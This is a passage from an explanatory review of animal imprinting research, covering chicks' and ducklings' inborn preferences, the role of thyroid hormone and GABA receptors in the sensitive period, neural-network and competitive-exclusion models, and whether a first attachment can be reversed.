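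Chicks that had hatched in darkness approached the dots of a walking hen rather than other moving dots. The review *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* describes two of the comparison displays. In one, a single frame of the walking hen moved vertically along the screen as a rigid shape. In the other, the dots moved in arbitrary directions. Both displays moved, so a liking for movement alone would not explain the chicks' choice. The dots of a walking cat attracted chicks just as well as those of a hen. Vallortigara and his colleagues suggest that chicks respond to the semi-rigid movement of vertebrates, whose bones keep their length while their joints bend.

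This preference may also need some experience to bring it out, though the experience need not include an animal. Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, trained chicks with a video of a rotating red toy and then gave them a choice between a point-light walking chick and dots that moved in a straight line. The preference for the point-light chick was generally weaker than the one for the toy. All the chicks that strongly preferred the point-light chick had imprinted well on the toy, but some that had imprinted well did not prefer it to the dots. In earlier work, the same laboratory had found that even randomly moving dots could induce a preference for a walking animal in day-old chicks.

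A plain circle can attract a chick if it changes speed as it moves. An object that speeds up with nothing pushing it is often alive. In *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) put chicks between two screens, each showing a red circle three centimetres wide moving from side to side. One circle moved at a steady speed of about 4.6 centimetres a second, and the other switched between about 3.4 and 19.6. Day-old chicks spent more time near the circle that changed speed, though the effect was fairly small. Chicks tested on the third day had no preference, but a thyroid hormone restored the preference in females.

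Some reported preferences are more elaborate. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, found that naive female chicks preferred two point-light hens facing each other to two standing back to back. Males had no preference, which the researchers attributed to males being less social. Because the effect appeared in only one sex, it needs to be replicated before we can rely on it much.

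Other predictions have failed. Animals usually travel with the same end in front, but *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* reports no preference for a moving shape that kept the same end in front. Females preferred the comparison shape, which nobody had predicted. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* is another negative result. Chicks seem to respond to a few particular cues that happen to be common in animals. If they hatched with a general idea of a living thing, we might expect them to respond to most of the signs by which people recognize one.

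### Newborn babies and faces

The work on chicks led Johnson to look for something similar in human babies. In 1991, he and John Morton proposed that newborns have a mechanism called Conspec that directs attention to anything with roughly the structure of a face. Three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background are enough. A separate learning process, Conlern, then picks up the details of individual faces, in much the same division of labour as in the chick.

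Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, showed chicks and human babies the same kind of picture pairs. Each pair was a colour photograph of a woman's face and a scrambled version with the same colours and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. Thirteen babies, between one and five days old, saw five such pairs. On average they spent 78 per cent of their looking time on the face and made 61 per cent of their turns of gaze towards it.

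Forty chicks were tested with one of the pairs, with one picture at each end of a short runway. The experimenters had reared them alone in lighted cages and covered their heads or eyes when handling them, so they had never seen a face before the test. Twenty-nine chicks went first to the human face and 11 to the scrambled picture. Overall, the chicks spent 71 per cent of their choosing time near the face.

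However, the scrambled picture does not look like any object, so chicks might also have preferred a photograph of a teapot to it. Other experiments deal better with this problem by rearranging the parts of a simple drawn face. In one such test, chicks preferred the face-like arrangement whether or not it had more features in its upper half than the alternative. Newborn babies also preferred naturally arranged faces to rearranged ones in several studies, beginning with one by Goren and colleagues in 1975. Rosa Salva and Farroni's group list 13 papers on newborns from 1975 to 2005 with results that favour a face preference, although they call their summary of the literature partial.

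Researchers still disagree about whether babies prefer faces as such. In a 2004 study, newborns preferred natural faces, but they also preferred patterns with more high-contrast features in the upper part. A general liking for top-heavy patterns would make a baby look at faces, because two eyes sit above one mouth. But Farroni and her colleagues found in 2005 that newborns preferred the face only when its light and dark areas were the normal way round, which would make sense if they were looking for something like dark eyes on a lighter face. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* points out, however, that reversing light and dark may make any pattern harder for a newborn to see, so the lack of a preference for reversed faces is not conclusive.

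The preference also changes as babies grow. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, most studies find no preference for still pictures of faces between one and three months of age, but studies consistently find one again after about three and a half months. Restless babies are hard to test, which could explain some of the gap. But if the gap is real, older babies' interest in faces may depend on what they have learned since birth, and may not simply continue the newborn's preference.

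The other major objection is that newborns may learn about faces very quickly. The babies compared with the chicks had been looking at people for at least a day. The older babies looked at the face no more than the younger ones did, but 13 babies are too few to settle the matter. *Face detection mechanisms* cites reports of a face preference a few minutes after birth, and even in the womb. The chicks had the preference without any chance to learn about faces, so a vertebrate can have it without learning. This makes an unlearned preference in babies more plausible but doesn't prove it.

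Monkeys are closer relatives, and experimenters can control what they see for much longer. The review *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing any faces. They still preferred faces, and human faces attracted them as much as monkey faces did. After the macaques saw only human or only monkey faces, their preference shifted towards the kind they had seen. As with the chicks, a broad preference came first, and experience then made it more specific.

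### Ducklings that hear themselves

Chicks also seem to have an inborn preference for certain sounds, since Spalding's chicks ran to a hen's call they had never heard. But they had presumably heard themselves and one another peeping. The American psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb studied, mostly in mallard ducklings, whether hearing such peeping matters.

He first found that naive mallard ducklings and domestic chicks each prefer the parental call of their own species. Learning could weaken the preference but not easily reverse it. Mallard ducklings that had briefly followed a model playing a wood duck's call later preferred that call to a chicken's, but they still preferred a mallard's to both. Even after long exposure to the wood duck's call, they liked it only as much as the mallard's.

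Gottlieb then tested whether the preference was present before hatching. He played calls to mallard embryos in the egg, 12 to 24 hours before they were due to hatch, and recorded how often they clapped their bills. Embryos that had been incubated together clapped more when they heard a mallard's parental call, but not when they heard a wood duck, a chicken or other ducklings. Embryos incubated alone did not respond differently to the mallard call at that stage, but they preferred it a day after hatching, so isolation from their siblings seemed to have delayed the preference rather than prevented it.

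An isolated embryo can still hear its own voice, so Gottlieb also temporarily silenced some isolated embryos. They still developed a preference for the mallard call, but it was less specific. To keep the normal preference after hatching, ducklings needed to have heard a particular embryonic call with four notes a second at the right time before hatching. Versions of the call at other rates did not work.

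Nobody had taught these ducklings their mother's call, but their preference for it still depended on hearing sounds they made themselves. A researcher who had only kept them away from adult mallards might reasonably have concluded that the preference needed no experience with sound.

### What can "innate" mean?

Gottlieb's results illustrate a criticism that another American psychologist, Daniel Lehrman, had made of Lorenz in 1953. Lehrman argued that a behaviour should not be called innate just because it appears in an animal reared in isolation. Such an experiment shows only that the behaviour does not depend on whatever the experimenter removed. An animal that has never met its own species has still experienced its own body and movements, and whatever it sensed in the egg. Lehrman also worried that the word "innate" would discourage researchers from asking how a behaviour develops, because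 it sounds like an answer to that question.

Bolhuis likewise considers it misleading to divide the causes of development into innate and experiential ones. Experience contributes in several ways besides teaching. A session in the running wheel starts the development of the preference for heads. Exposure to plain white light makes chicks quicker to follow a conspicuous object. Hearing the embryonic call helps a duckling keep its preference for a mallard's call.

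The usual nativist reply is that these experiences lack the relevant information. Lorenz argued in a 1965 book that the important question is how an animal gets information about its environment. That information can come from natural selection acting on the animal's ancestors or from the animal's own learning. The chicks that ran in a dark wheel and the chicks that heard music both came to prefer an animal's head, though neither experience contained any information about heads. Rosa-Salva and her colleagues make the same point about the music, which they think changed the chicks' general state, perhaps by arousing them. If the chicks didn't get the pattern of a head from experience, it must have come from the way their brains develop, which selection has shaped. Breeds of chick also differ in how strongly they prefer the hen, as we would expect if this account is right.

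This reply is convincing for the chick's preference for heads, but less so for the duckling's preference for a call, which depended on hearing calls at one particular rate. The duckling may be learning from its own voice part of what it later listens for in its mother's. A nativist can answer that the duckling develops that voice without a teacher, so the information still comes from inside the animal. But then the preference can be both inherited and learned, and asking which it is will not tell us much.

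The head preference is not innate if the word means that the chick needs no experience, or that later experience can't affect its choices. The word is still useful if it means that the animal did not learn the preference from the things it prefers. Lehrman's warning still applies, because an inborn preference may depend on an experience so ordinary that nobody thinks to remove it, such as being jostled on the first day of life or hearing oneself peep inside an egg. An animal that grows up without that experience may not develop the preference normally, even if its genes are normal.

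## What starts and ends the sensitive period?

The best-known figures on the timing of imprinting come from Eckhard Hess, who tested ducklings of different ages with a conspicuous object. The percentage of positive responses rose until about 15 hours after hatching, then fell to almost zero by 30 hours. Hess found much the same in chicks. If these limits held generally, a duckling that first met its mother late on its second day would be too old to imprint on her.

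Other experiments have found much later limits. In a 1970 study that Bolhuis contrasts with Hess's, Smith and Nott got chicks to start following a stimulus that combined sight and sound up to ten days after hatching, and the chicks kept following it until they were at least 28 days old. Following an object does not prove that a chick prefers it, so this is not evidence that ten-day-old chicks can imprint. But chicks clearly don't lose interest in new objects at 30 hours, and they can still learn at that age. On the running disc, 30-hour-old chicks had higher preference scores than 24-hour-old ones.

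Moltz and Stettner reared ducklings in diffuse, unpatterned light, and these birds went on responding to a conspicuous object at ages when ducklings normally stop. Earlier visual experience can therefore shift the end of the sensitive period, so age alone can't set it.

### Does learning end the period?

Sluckin and Salzen suggested in 1961 that imprinting ends its own sensitive period. A naive duckling approaches almost any conspicuous object. Once attached to one, it avoids unfamiliar objects. An experimenter who then shows it a red box will see it run away and may conclude that it is too old to imprint, when in fact it has already imprinted on something else.

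On this account, the period lasts as long as the bird needs to find an object and learn it. With a mother in the nest, this takes hours. A duckling that sees only patternless light has nothing to learn, so it should stay responsive longer, as Moltz and Stettner found. The account also explains why experimenters can often get a bird to accept a second object eventually by forcing the bird to stay with it.

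A bird that avoids new objects may still be able to learn about them. Gabriel Horn saw no evidence that older chicks lose the ability to form a memory of a new object. He suggested that the change is in the link between such a memory and the system that controls approach. Similarly, McCabe says the brain may stay capable of imprinting after the bird's behaviour suggests that the sensitive period is over.

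The obvious test is to keep some birds from imprinting on anything and see whether they stay responsive as they get older, but this is difficult because a chick in a lit pen always has something to look at. Bateson found in 1964 that chicks learn what the walls of their pen look like, and later approach and follow objects that resemble them. In an experiment described in McCabe's newer review, chicks that had lived with a patterned wall learned to choose a new pattern over the familiar one for a reward faster than chicks that had seen neither pattern. They had evidently learned something about the wall without any training. So if a five-day-old chick ignores a red box, it may be too old to imprint, or it may have already imprinted on the walls of its pen.

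Chicks reared in the dark can't see the walls, but they also miss ordinary visual experience, and exposure to even plain white light makes chicks quicker to follow. If a chick fails to imprint after four days in darkness, the cause could be its age or the darkness.

The main rival explanation, from Howard Hoffman, is that fear of new things grows with age whether or not the bird has imprinted. It has some support, as Lorenzi and colleagues cite findings that chicks increasingly avoid things from the third day on, and that this change comes later in males than in females. Both explanations predict that an older bird in an ordinary pen will run from a strange object. Their predictions differ for an older bird that has had nothing to become attached to, but such a bird is very hard to produce.

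### A hormone that rises before hatching

A third possibility is that something in the chick's body makes it ready to imprint at a certain age. The leading candidate is thyroid hormone. The thyroid gland releases mainly thyroxine, or T4, and enzymes elsewhere in the body convert T4 into a more active form called T3.

Both forms rise steeply at the end of incubation. De Groef, Grommen and Darras (2013), in *Hatching the Cleidoic Egg*, measured both in chicken embryos. T4 in the blood rose from about 2 picomoles per millilitre on day 14 to about 13 on day 20, when the embryo first pushes its beak into the egg's air chamber. T3 rose ninefold, from 0.5 to 4.5, between day 19 and that moment.

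In 2012 Koichi Homma's laboratory at Teikyo University in Tokyo reported that the thyroid hormone T3 determines when chicks can imprint. T3 in a chick's brain peaks around hatching and falls back to a low level by the fifth day. Training on an imprinting object temporarily raises it again, because the cells that line the brain's blood vessels make more of an enzyme called Dio2, which turns T4 from the blood into T3, and the T3 passes into the brain. Trained chicks had about 1.7 times as much T3 in their brains as chicks kept in the dark. After a short training session, chicks that had learned well had more T3 in their brains than those that had learned badly.

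To test whether the hormone caused learning or just accompanied it, the researchers blocked Dio2 in day-old chicks with a drug called iopanoic acid. The chicks then imprinted poorly. In their experiments, which used two one-hour training sessions with a rotating toy block, chicks reared in darkness could imprint during the first three days but not on the fourth. However, an injection of T3 half an hour before training gave four- and six-day-old chicks a strong preference for the block. Caffeine, dopamine, serotonin and testosterone had no comparable effect, which makes it unlikely that T3 worked simply by making the chicks more alert.

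Miura and colleagues repeated both parts of this experiment in collaboration with the same laboratory. They injected 200 microlitres of a 10-micromolar T3 solution (a little over a millionth of a gram of the hormone) into a leg vein of four-day-old chicks. These chicks imprinted much better than chicks injected with the same solution without T3 (p < 0.0001). In day-old chicks, the same volume of 1-millimolar iopanoic acid greatly reduced imprinting. If the treated and control groups were equal in size, the test statistics imply differences of about 2.5 standard deviations on day four and 2.7 on day one. These effects are very large, but with only 22 and 20 chicks, their true sizes could be quite different.

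T3 also has a longer-lasting effect, which Homma's laboratory calls memory priming. Chicks that received T3 on their first day could still imprint on their eighth, although a first injection on the eighth day did not work. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* distinguishes this chronic action from the acute one, which lets older chicks imprint about half an hour after an injection.

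Imprinting itself had the same priming effect. Chicks that had imprinted on a yellow block on day one could learn a red one on day four, but untrained chicks could not. This seems to conflict with the self-ending account, because the first attachment should have made the second harder to form. However, the researchers tested the red block against an unfamiliar grey one, not the yellow one, so the chicks may have learned to like red while still preferring yellow. The self-ending account could therefore be right about which object a bird will choose, but wrong if it implies that the bird has become less able to learn.

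Several kinds of learning, including imprinting, may depend on T3, so the rise in the hormone may not be a timer for imprinting alone. *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks* (2024) reports that imprinted chicks did better than unimprinted ones at tasks in which the correct response changed, and that T3 gave unimprinted chicks similar flexibility.

A first injection of thyroid hormone on day eight or ten did not restore imprinting, and McCabe notes that the hormone has not extended the sensitive period beyond about ten days after hatching. Something else must also help to end it. Homma's group suggested myelin, the insulation that forms around nerve fibres as the brain matures, but this was a guess based on work on vision in mice.

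### A shortage before hatching

All these treatments took place after hatching. Serizawa, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*, asked whether the earlier rise also matters. Other researchers had already treated embryos on day 14 of incubation with methimazole, which stops the thyroid from making its hormones. Those chicks imprinted badly, but some hatched three days late, so the drug may have impaired imprinting only by slowing their whole development.

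Serizawa and colleagues therefore waited until the last three days of incubation and injected 10 micromoles of methimazole a day into the egg's air chamber. Twelve hours before hatching, T4 in the blood was lower than in control embryos, but an hour after hatching it was back to normal. The chicks hatched on time and weighed as much as the controls.

At 30 hours old, the chicks had two training sessions on the running disc. In the first session, the treated chicks ran about as far towards the object as the controls did. In the second, the controls kept running towards it, but the treated chicks ran significantly less and afterwards had lower preference scores. The shortage had ended more than a day before training, so it must have affected the chicks' brains or bodies before training began.

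The cause might have been physical, because thyroid hormones also help to control muscle growth, the switch to breathing with lungs and the ability to keep warm, according to De Groef and colleagues. A chick with slightly weaker muscles might tire in its second hour on a sloping disc. The normal first session is some evidence against general weakness, but not against poor stamina. The behavioural experiment used only 21 chicks, so the study is best read as support for a role for thyroid hormones before hatching, which still needs confirming.

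### Two receptors that change places

Homma's laboratory then studied what T3 changes in the brain. Nerve cells inhibit one another with a chemical called GABA, which acts on two main types of receptor, GABA-A and GABA-B. In *GABA-A and GABA-B Receptors in Filial Imprinting*, Aoki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) measured the activity of a gene for each type in the forebrains of chicks kept in the dark. On day one, the GABA-B gene was more active. By day five, its activity had fallen and the GABA-A gene's activity had risen above it.

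The researchers then injected drugs into the IMM, the area that stores the memory of the imprinting object, and trained the chicks with a blue block about half an hour later.

| Drug | Action | Trained on day 1 | Trained on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGP52432 (1 millimolar) | Blocks GABA-B | Weaker preference | No significant change |
| Baclofen (20 micromolar) | Activates GABA-B | No significant change | Stronger preference |
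| Muscimol (5 millimolar) | Activates GABA-A | Weaker preference | No significant change |
| Bicuculline (5 millimolar) | Blocks GABA-A | No significant change | Stronger preference |

The pattern fits the idea that GABA-B receptors help a chick to imprint and GABA-A receptors hinder it. The null results fit too, because day-old chicks already imprint well and four-day-old chicks have little preference to lose. In another experiment, four-day-old chicks received baclofen, bicuculline or both, at about a fifteenth of the strength that had worked before. Neither drug had a significant effect alone, but together they restored imprinting (p < 0.001).

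Aoki and colleagues place these receptors downstream of T3, meaning that the hormone works partly through them. Muscimol and CGP52432 both weakened the effect of a T3 injection on day four. This is not strong evidence about the order of events, since both drugs also impair imprinting in untreated day-old chicks and might interfere with any learning of this kind. Better evidence is that baclofen or bicuculline could replace T3 on day four. But neither drug, when given on day one, helped chicks imprint on day four, whereas T3 given on day one does. The receptors can therefore account for the hormone's immediate effect but not for priming.

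The gene measurements also came from the whole forebrain, so we can't tell from them how much the balance changes in the IMM. And the control chicks had a needle inserted but no fluid injected, which makes them an imperfect comparison.

The researchers tested only chicks that had run up to the block at least 500 times during training, yet the four-day-old control chicks still did not come to prefer it as the drug-treated chicks did. Fear of a strange object is a poor explanation for this. An earlier attachment to something else they had seen is also a poor explanation, because they had grown up in the dark. Something in the process that turns exposure into a preference seems to have changed with age, contrary to what Horn supposed.

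### Inborn preferences have periods too

Johnson, Davies and Horn found in 1989 that a session in a dark running wheel brought out chicks' preference for a stuffed hen only if the chicks were between about 20 and 40 hours old at the time of the session. They varied the age of treatment and the age of testing separately, so the result was not due to testing some chicks too soon.

Bolhuis calls this a sensitive period only in a descriptive sense. A longer or different experience might work at other ages, as it does in imprinting.

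Other inborn preferences fade after they appear. In Lorenzi and colleagues' experiment, untreated chicks' preference for the circle that changed speed over the steady one averaged 0.44 standard deviations above chance on day one and 0.08 on day three. The researchers then tested whether T3 was responsible. Day-old chicks given iopanoic acid had no significant preference (0.14), while those injected with an inactive solution had a strong one (1.01).

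To try to revive the preference on day three, Lorenzi's group injected a 100-micromolar T3 solution into the chicks' thighs an hour before the test. Females given T3 preferred the circle that changed speed, by 0.63 standard deviations, while females injected with the inactive solution preferred the steady circle, by 1.0. The difference between the two groups was very large, at 1.59, but much of it came from the controls, which did not behave like uninjected chicks. The researchers think the needle prick may have frightened the controls away from the more lifelike object. Males given T3 had no significant preference and, if anything, tended towards the steady circle.

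T3 has also not clearly revived the preference for a walking animal made of dots. In Miura's four-day-old chicks it raised the average score, but not significantly (p = 0.080). The same chicks imprinted well, so the evidence that T3 restores inborn preferences is weaker than the evidence that it restores imprinting.

Lorenzi and her colleagues doubt that the similar effects of T3 are a coincidence. A chick that regained its ability to imprint but not its attraction to animals might become attached to the wrong thing, so they argue that the two should be linked in time and share a mechanism. This is a good reason for evolution to have linked them, but thyroid hormone influences so much of a young bird's development that both could depend on it without having evolved together.

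### A network without a timer

A sensitive period can also arise in a system with no clock and no hormones, as it did in a computer model of imprinting that Randall O'Reilly and Mark Johnson built in 1994. As McCabe describes it, the model has an input layer, which represents the area that sends visual information to the IMM, and two further layers that represent parts of the IMM. Each layer excites the next, the last layer also excites the one before it, and neighbouring units in the last layer inhibit each other.

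The connections change by a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. When two connected units are active together, the connection between them gets stronger. In its simplest form:

change in connection strength = learning rate × activity of the sending unit × activity of the receiving unit

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the sending unit's activity is 1 whenever a red box is in view, and the receiving unit's activity equals the connection's strength. If that strength starts at 0.50, the first sight of the box adds 0.05, bringing it to 0.55. The second adds 0.055, because the receiving unit is now more active. Each sighting strengthens the connection more than the last, until it reaches the model's maximum.

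The units also stay active briefly after their input stops. When the box moves across the field of view, units that responded to its previous position are still active as it reaches the next one. The network therefore links the two positions, and it comes to respond to the box wherever it appears.

This kind of learning can also make the network hard to change. After long exposure to the box, some units respond to it strongly. If a blue cylinder that shares some features with the box then appears, those units may respond first and inhibit neighbours that could have learned about the cylinder. After a short exposure to the box, the network can learn about the cylinder more easily. According to McCabe, the model's predictions include a sensitive period that ends once learning reaches a certain level, and only a limited ability to switch to a second object.

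Nothing in the network changes with age, so it is a precise version of the self-ending account and shows that a sensitive period can occur without a timer. But the network's sensitive period should stay open for as long as it receives no visual input. The chicks in Homma's laboratory were kept in the dark, yet they could not imprint on day four. Unless the darkness itself prevented imprinting, real chicks must have some mechanism that the model lacks.

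### How much of the timing is inborn?

The start of the period seems to be mostly inborn. A newly hatched chick can't follow anything until its eyes and legs work well enough, and the rise in thyroid hormone begins inside the egg. Gottlieb reported in 1961 that ducklings' following depended on their developmental age, counted from the start of embryonic growth. This differs from time since hatching because ducklings don't all hatch at the same stage of development. Landsberg found in 1976 that both measures mattered. If so, hatching or the experience that follows it also affects the timing, though the bird is already nearly ready by then.

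Comparisons between species support the same conclusion. In quail, turkeys and mallards, thyroid hormone rises around hatching much as it does in chickens. In starlings, great tits and ring doves, whose young hatch blind and helpless, it reaches adult levels only days or weeks after hatching. The early rise may have evolved because a chick that can wander off on its first day benefits from being ready to learn whom to follow that day. But precocial chicks also need the hormone to get out of the egg, so the rise may have evolved for hatching, with imprinting making use of it afterwards.

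Experience influences the end of the period much more than the start. The change in GABA receptors occurred even in chicks that had seen nothing, which suggests that the brain's readiness to imprint declines on an inborn schedule. But Moltz and Stettner's ducklings stayed responsive for longer when they saw only blank light, and Homma's chicks could learn a new object on day four after a few hours of training on day one. The effect of training probably works through the same hormone, T3, since training brings T3 into the brain and an injection of T3 can replace training. Chicks therefore seem to inherit a readiness to imprint that fades if nothing happens, but that an early attachment can prolong.

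## Can the first attachment be undone?

Homma's chicks could still learn to like a second block days after imprinting on a first. The researchers did not test whether the chicks would give up the first block for the second, but Lorenz would have expected them to stay attached to the first.

As Bolhuis explains, Jaynes pointed out in 1956 that Lorenz's claim of irreversibility could mean two things. The strong claim is that a bird attached to one object will never direct its social behaviour at another. The weak claim is that it may do so but will not forget what it learned about the first. Lorenz's gosling and bittern fit a third reading, that a bird always prefers its first companion when it has the choice. An experimenter can refute the strong claim by getting an attached bird to follow something new, but can refute the third reading only if the bird chooses the new object over the old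 one.

### Replacing the first object

Salzen and Meyer showed in 1967 and 1968 that chicks can come to prefer a new object over the one they first became attached to. They hung a coloured ball in each chick's cage, green for some chicks and blue for others. After three days, the chicks preferred the ball they had lived with. Salzen and Meyer then replaced it with a ball of the other colour for another three days, and the chicks came to prefer the new ball. Cherfas and Scott later found the same reversal, as did Bolhuis and Bateson. It is therefore false that a bird will always prefer its first object.

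The experimenters took away these chicks' first ball and left them with the other one. Hoffman and his colleagues likewise used forced exposure to overcome birds' fear of a new object before the birds imprinted on it. The reversal experiments therefore show that a chick can change its attachment, but not that it would often do so if its first companion stayed nearby.

Lorenz's gosling lived with the turkey for much longer than Salzen and Meyer's chicks lived with their second ball, and it still preferred people. But it had also spent longer with its first companions, and it kept seeing Lorenz. With only one gosling, we can't tell which of these differences mattered, or whether geese are less flexible than chickens.

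Chicks can also transfer their attachment from one live hen to another. In a 1987 experiment by Kent, chicks spent three days with a hen and then preferred her to an unfamiliar one. After three days with a different hen, they preferred the second hen. Kent also found that chicks lost their preference for a familiar hen after four hours away from her.

This is surprisingly quick, since a preference for a lit box can last for days. One possible reason is that two hens look much more alike than a red box and a blue cylinder, so a small loss of memory might leave a chick unable to tell the hens apart. Or the chick may remember its own hen perfectly well but, after four hours alone, approach any hen it sees. A choice test can't distinguish between these explanations.

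Bateson suggests that this flexibility could help birds that nest in colonies, such as gulls. A chick that has lost its parents may survive if it can get other adults to feed it. But he also notes that adults may attack young that are not their own, so a chick has little reason to risk approaching a strange adult while its parents are alive. This may be why chicks avoid new companions at first but can accept one after enough time without the old one.

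A second attachment isn't necessarily final either. McCabe cites an experiment in which chicks imprinted on a third object after imprinting on two others.

### Does the chick forget the first object?

Cherfas and Scott repeated Salzen and Meyer's experiment, but isolated the chicks for three days after they had switched to the second object. When the chicks were tested again, their preference for the first object had returned.

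This suggests that they had remembered the first object all along, but McCabe points out that they might have forgotten both and gone back to whichever one they naturally liked better.

Bolhuis and Bateson (1990) gave chicks three days with one object, three days with another, and then three days with both together. When the objects differed only in colour, the chicks usually switched to the second object and then moved back towards the first once they had both, but they ended with no significant preference for either. When the objects differed in colour, shape and pattern, the chicks ended with a significant preference for the first one. This happened whichever object came first, so a natural liking for one of them can't explain it.

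This return to the first object is called a primacy effect. The chicks must have kept some memory of the first object to return to it, which supports the weak claim, at least over the nine days of the experiment. The weaker result with similar objects doesn't show that those chicks had forgotten the first one, since an animal can remember something without preferring it.

In *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021) tested memory and preference in separate experiments. On their first day, chicks lived with either a blue cube or a green hourglass moving across a screen. For the next two days they saw a pink cylinder instead. Some chicks then had three days to choose between their first object and the pink cylinder. On average, they spent 63 per cent of their choosing time near the cylinder.

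Individual chicks differed widely from the average. Of the 31 with complete recordings, 10 significantly preferred the cylinder, 3 significantly preferred their first object, and 18 had no significant preference. So most of these chicks had not clearly switched to the second object, although the group as a whole had.

Other chicks had the same three days of exposure but then chose between the blue and green objects, having seen only one of them before. Chicks that had started with blue spent 83 per cent of their choosing time near it. Those that had started with green spent only 42 per cent near green and the other 58 per cent near blue.

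The chicks that started with green had apparently not forgotten it. If neither group had remembered its first day, both should have spent about the same share of their time near blue, but the shares differed by 25 percentage points, more than five times the standard error of the difference. Chicks like blue better than green to begin with, so an early day with green had apparently weakened this preference without reversing it.

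In another experiment that McCabe describes, researchers tried to measure how much of a reversal comes from losing the old preference and how much from gaining a new one. All the chicks trained with one object for two hours, and some then trained with a second object for three hours. Afterward, each chick chose between the first object and either the second object or one it had never seen.

The extra training weakened the chicks' preference for the first object over the unfamiliar one, which suggests that the first object had become somewhat less attractive. Their preference for the first object over the second fell further, because the second had also become more attractive. The researchers estimated that learning about the second object strengthened its connections about 4.3 times as much as it weakened those of the first. If so, a chick that changes its preference has mostly gained a new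 attachment and lost only a little of the old one. But the estimate depends on a particular model of learning, and the chicks may have become more willing to approach anything new.

Nerve cells in the IMM also change when a chick meets new companions. Town found that these cells responded less to the imprinting object in chicks that had trained alone and then lived with other chicks for nine hours. This drop was largely on the left side of the brain, while cells on the right became more responsive to a new object. The chicks' preference for the original object also fell. The memory therefore changes after it is stored, even if enough of it survives for the preference to return.

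### Why a hen is harder to replace than a box

Boakes and Panter reported in 1985 that chicks would not replace a live hen with an artificial object. For the first two days after hatching, half their chicks lived with a hen and half with a moving toy windmill. Both the hen and the windmill could quiet a chick's distress calls. The chicks then spent three days with a moving cup. Those that had lived with the windmill became attached to the cup, but those that had lived with the hen did not.

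Kent's chicks replaced one hen with another, so Boakes and Panter went too far in suggesting that imprinting is irreversible if the first object is a live hen. The hen-reared chicks may have rejected the cup because it was a poor substitute for a hen. But a live hen also provides warmth and responds to her chicks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether her appearance was the reason.

In 1988, Bolhuis and Trooster avoided this problem by using a rotating stuffed jungle fowl and a rotating red box, matched for attractiveness. They trained day-old chicks with one object, tested them, trained them with the other the next day, and tested them again. Training with the fowl significantly changed the preference of chicks that had started with the box, but training with the box did not change the preference of chicks that had started with the fowl. This difference appeared even when the chicks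 trained first with the box had scored higher on the first test, so a weaker initial preference does not explain it.

Bolhuis explains the result by combining memory with the chick's inborn preference for things with a head and neck. A chick that started with the fowl prefers it for both reasons, while a chick that started with the box remembers the box but has an inborn preference for the fowl. Two hens match the inborn preference equally well, so a chick's choice between them depends on what it has learned. An attachment is therefore easier to reverse when the new object matches the inborn preference better than the first one did.

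Chicks trained with the box may have shifted towards the fowl partly because they were a day older, which complicates this explanation. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) observed such a shift after giving chicks three 40-minute sessions with either a stuffed fowl or a red box. Ten minutes after training, the box-trained chicks preferred their training object more strongly than the fowl-trained chicks preferred theirs. By the next day, the box-trained chicks' preference had weakened, although they had not trained with the fowl.

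The chicks then spent 40 minutes with the object they had not trained with. Ten minutes later, both groups had a weaker preference for their original object. After another day, the chicks that had started with the fowl directed 67 per cent of their running towards it, so the box had only temporarily weakened their preference. The chicks that had started with the box directed 48 per cent of their running towards the box, so they had essentially no preference.

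This agrees with Bolhuis and Trooster's result, but the statistical evidence for a difference between the groups across the tests was weak (p = 0.09). The experiment also had no group that waited until the final test without seeing the second object, so we can't tell how much of the loss of preference in the chicks that started with the box came from training with the fowl and how much would have happened anyway. In a separate group, another session with the box brought the preference for it back to a high level, so the overnight drop did not mean the chicks had forgotten the box.

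Long exposure can also make an attachment harder to reverse. In a 1981 experiment, Hindman kept chicks with either another chick or a guinea pig for three weeks. When the chicks were moved in with the other kind of animal, their preferences changed but did not reverse. Both animals have heads, so the inborn preference for heads may have mattered less than the three weeks of exposure.

Lemaire and her colleagues found that colour and length of exposure both affected how stable a preference was. After one day with the green object, chicks at first preferred it to the blue one, spending 65 per cent of their choosing time near it, but two days later they had no preference. Chicks that had started with blue kept their preference, averaging 62 per cent. The chicks could see both objects throughout the choice tests, so those that started with green may have become attached to blue as well. After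 three days with one object, both groups kept a preference for it, averaging 69 per cent.

But chicks that had started with blue, the more attractive colour, switched to the pink cylinder about as much as those that had started with green. Perhaps they liked pink as much as blue, or a liking for a colour may protect an attachment less than the preference for a head does.

### Competition for a limited number of links

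In the 1980s, Bateson proposed a model he called competitive exclusion to explain how a chick can change its preference and later return to the first object. The name recalls a rule in ecology, described in Lancaster University's *Competitive exclusion model*, that when two species compete for the same niche, one eventually drives the other to extinction. In Bateson's model, however, an object can regain influence it has lost.

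The model has a recognition system, which can store information about many objects, and an executive system, which controls behaviour such as approach. The executive system has only a limited number of places for links from these memories. When a chick spends time with an object, the memory of that object takes up some of the places, and no other object can then take them. Links weaken when the chick does not use them, but recover when it uses them again.

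Suppose the executive system has ten places, and a chick spends three days with a red box. The box takes six places, and each link has a strength of 1. An experimenter then replaces the box with a blue cylinder for three days. The cylinder can take only the four remaining places, while the links to the box weaken to half their strength. Finally, the chick spends three days with both objects, and the links to the box recover. If the chick approaches each object in proportion to the total strength of its links, its preference changes as follows.

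| Stage | Strength for the box | Strength for the cylinder | Preference score for the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the box | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0 | 100 |
| After the cylinder | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 43 |
| After both together | 6 × 1 = 6 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 60 |

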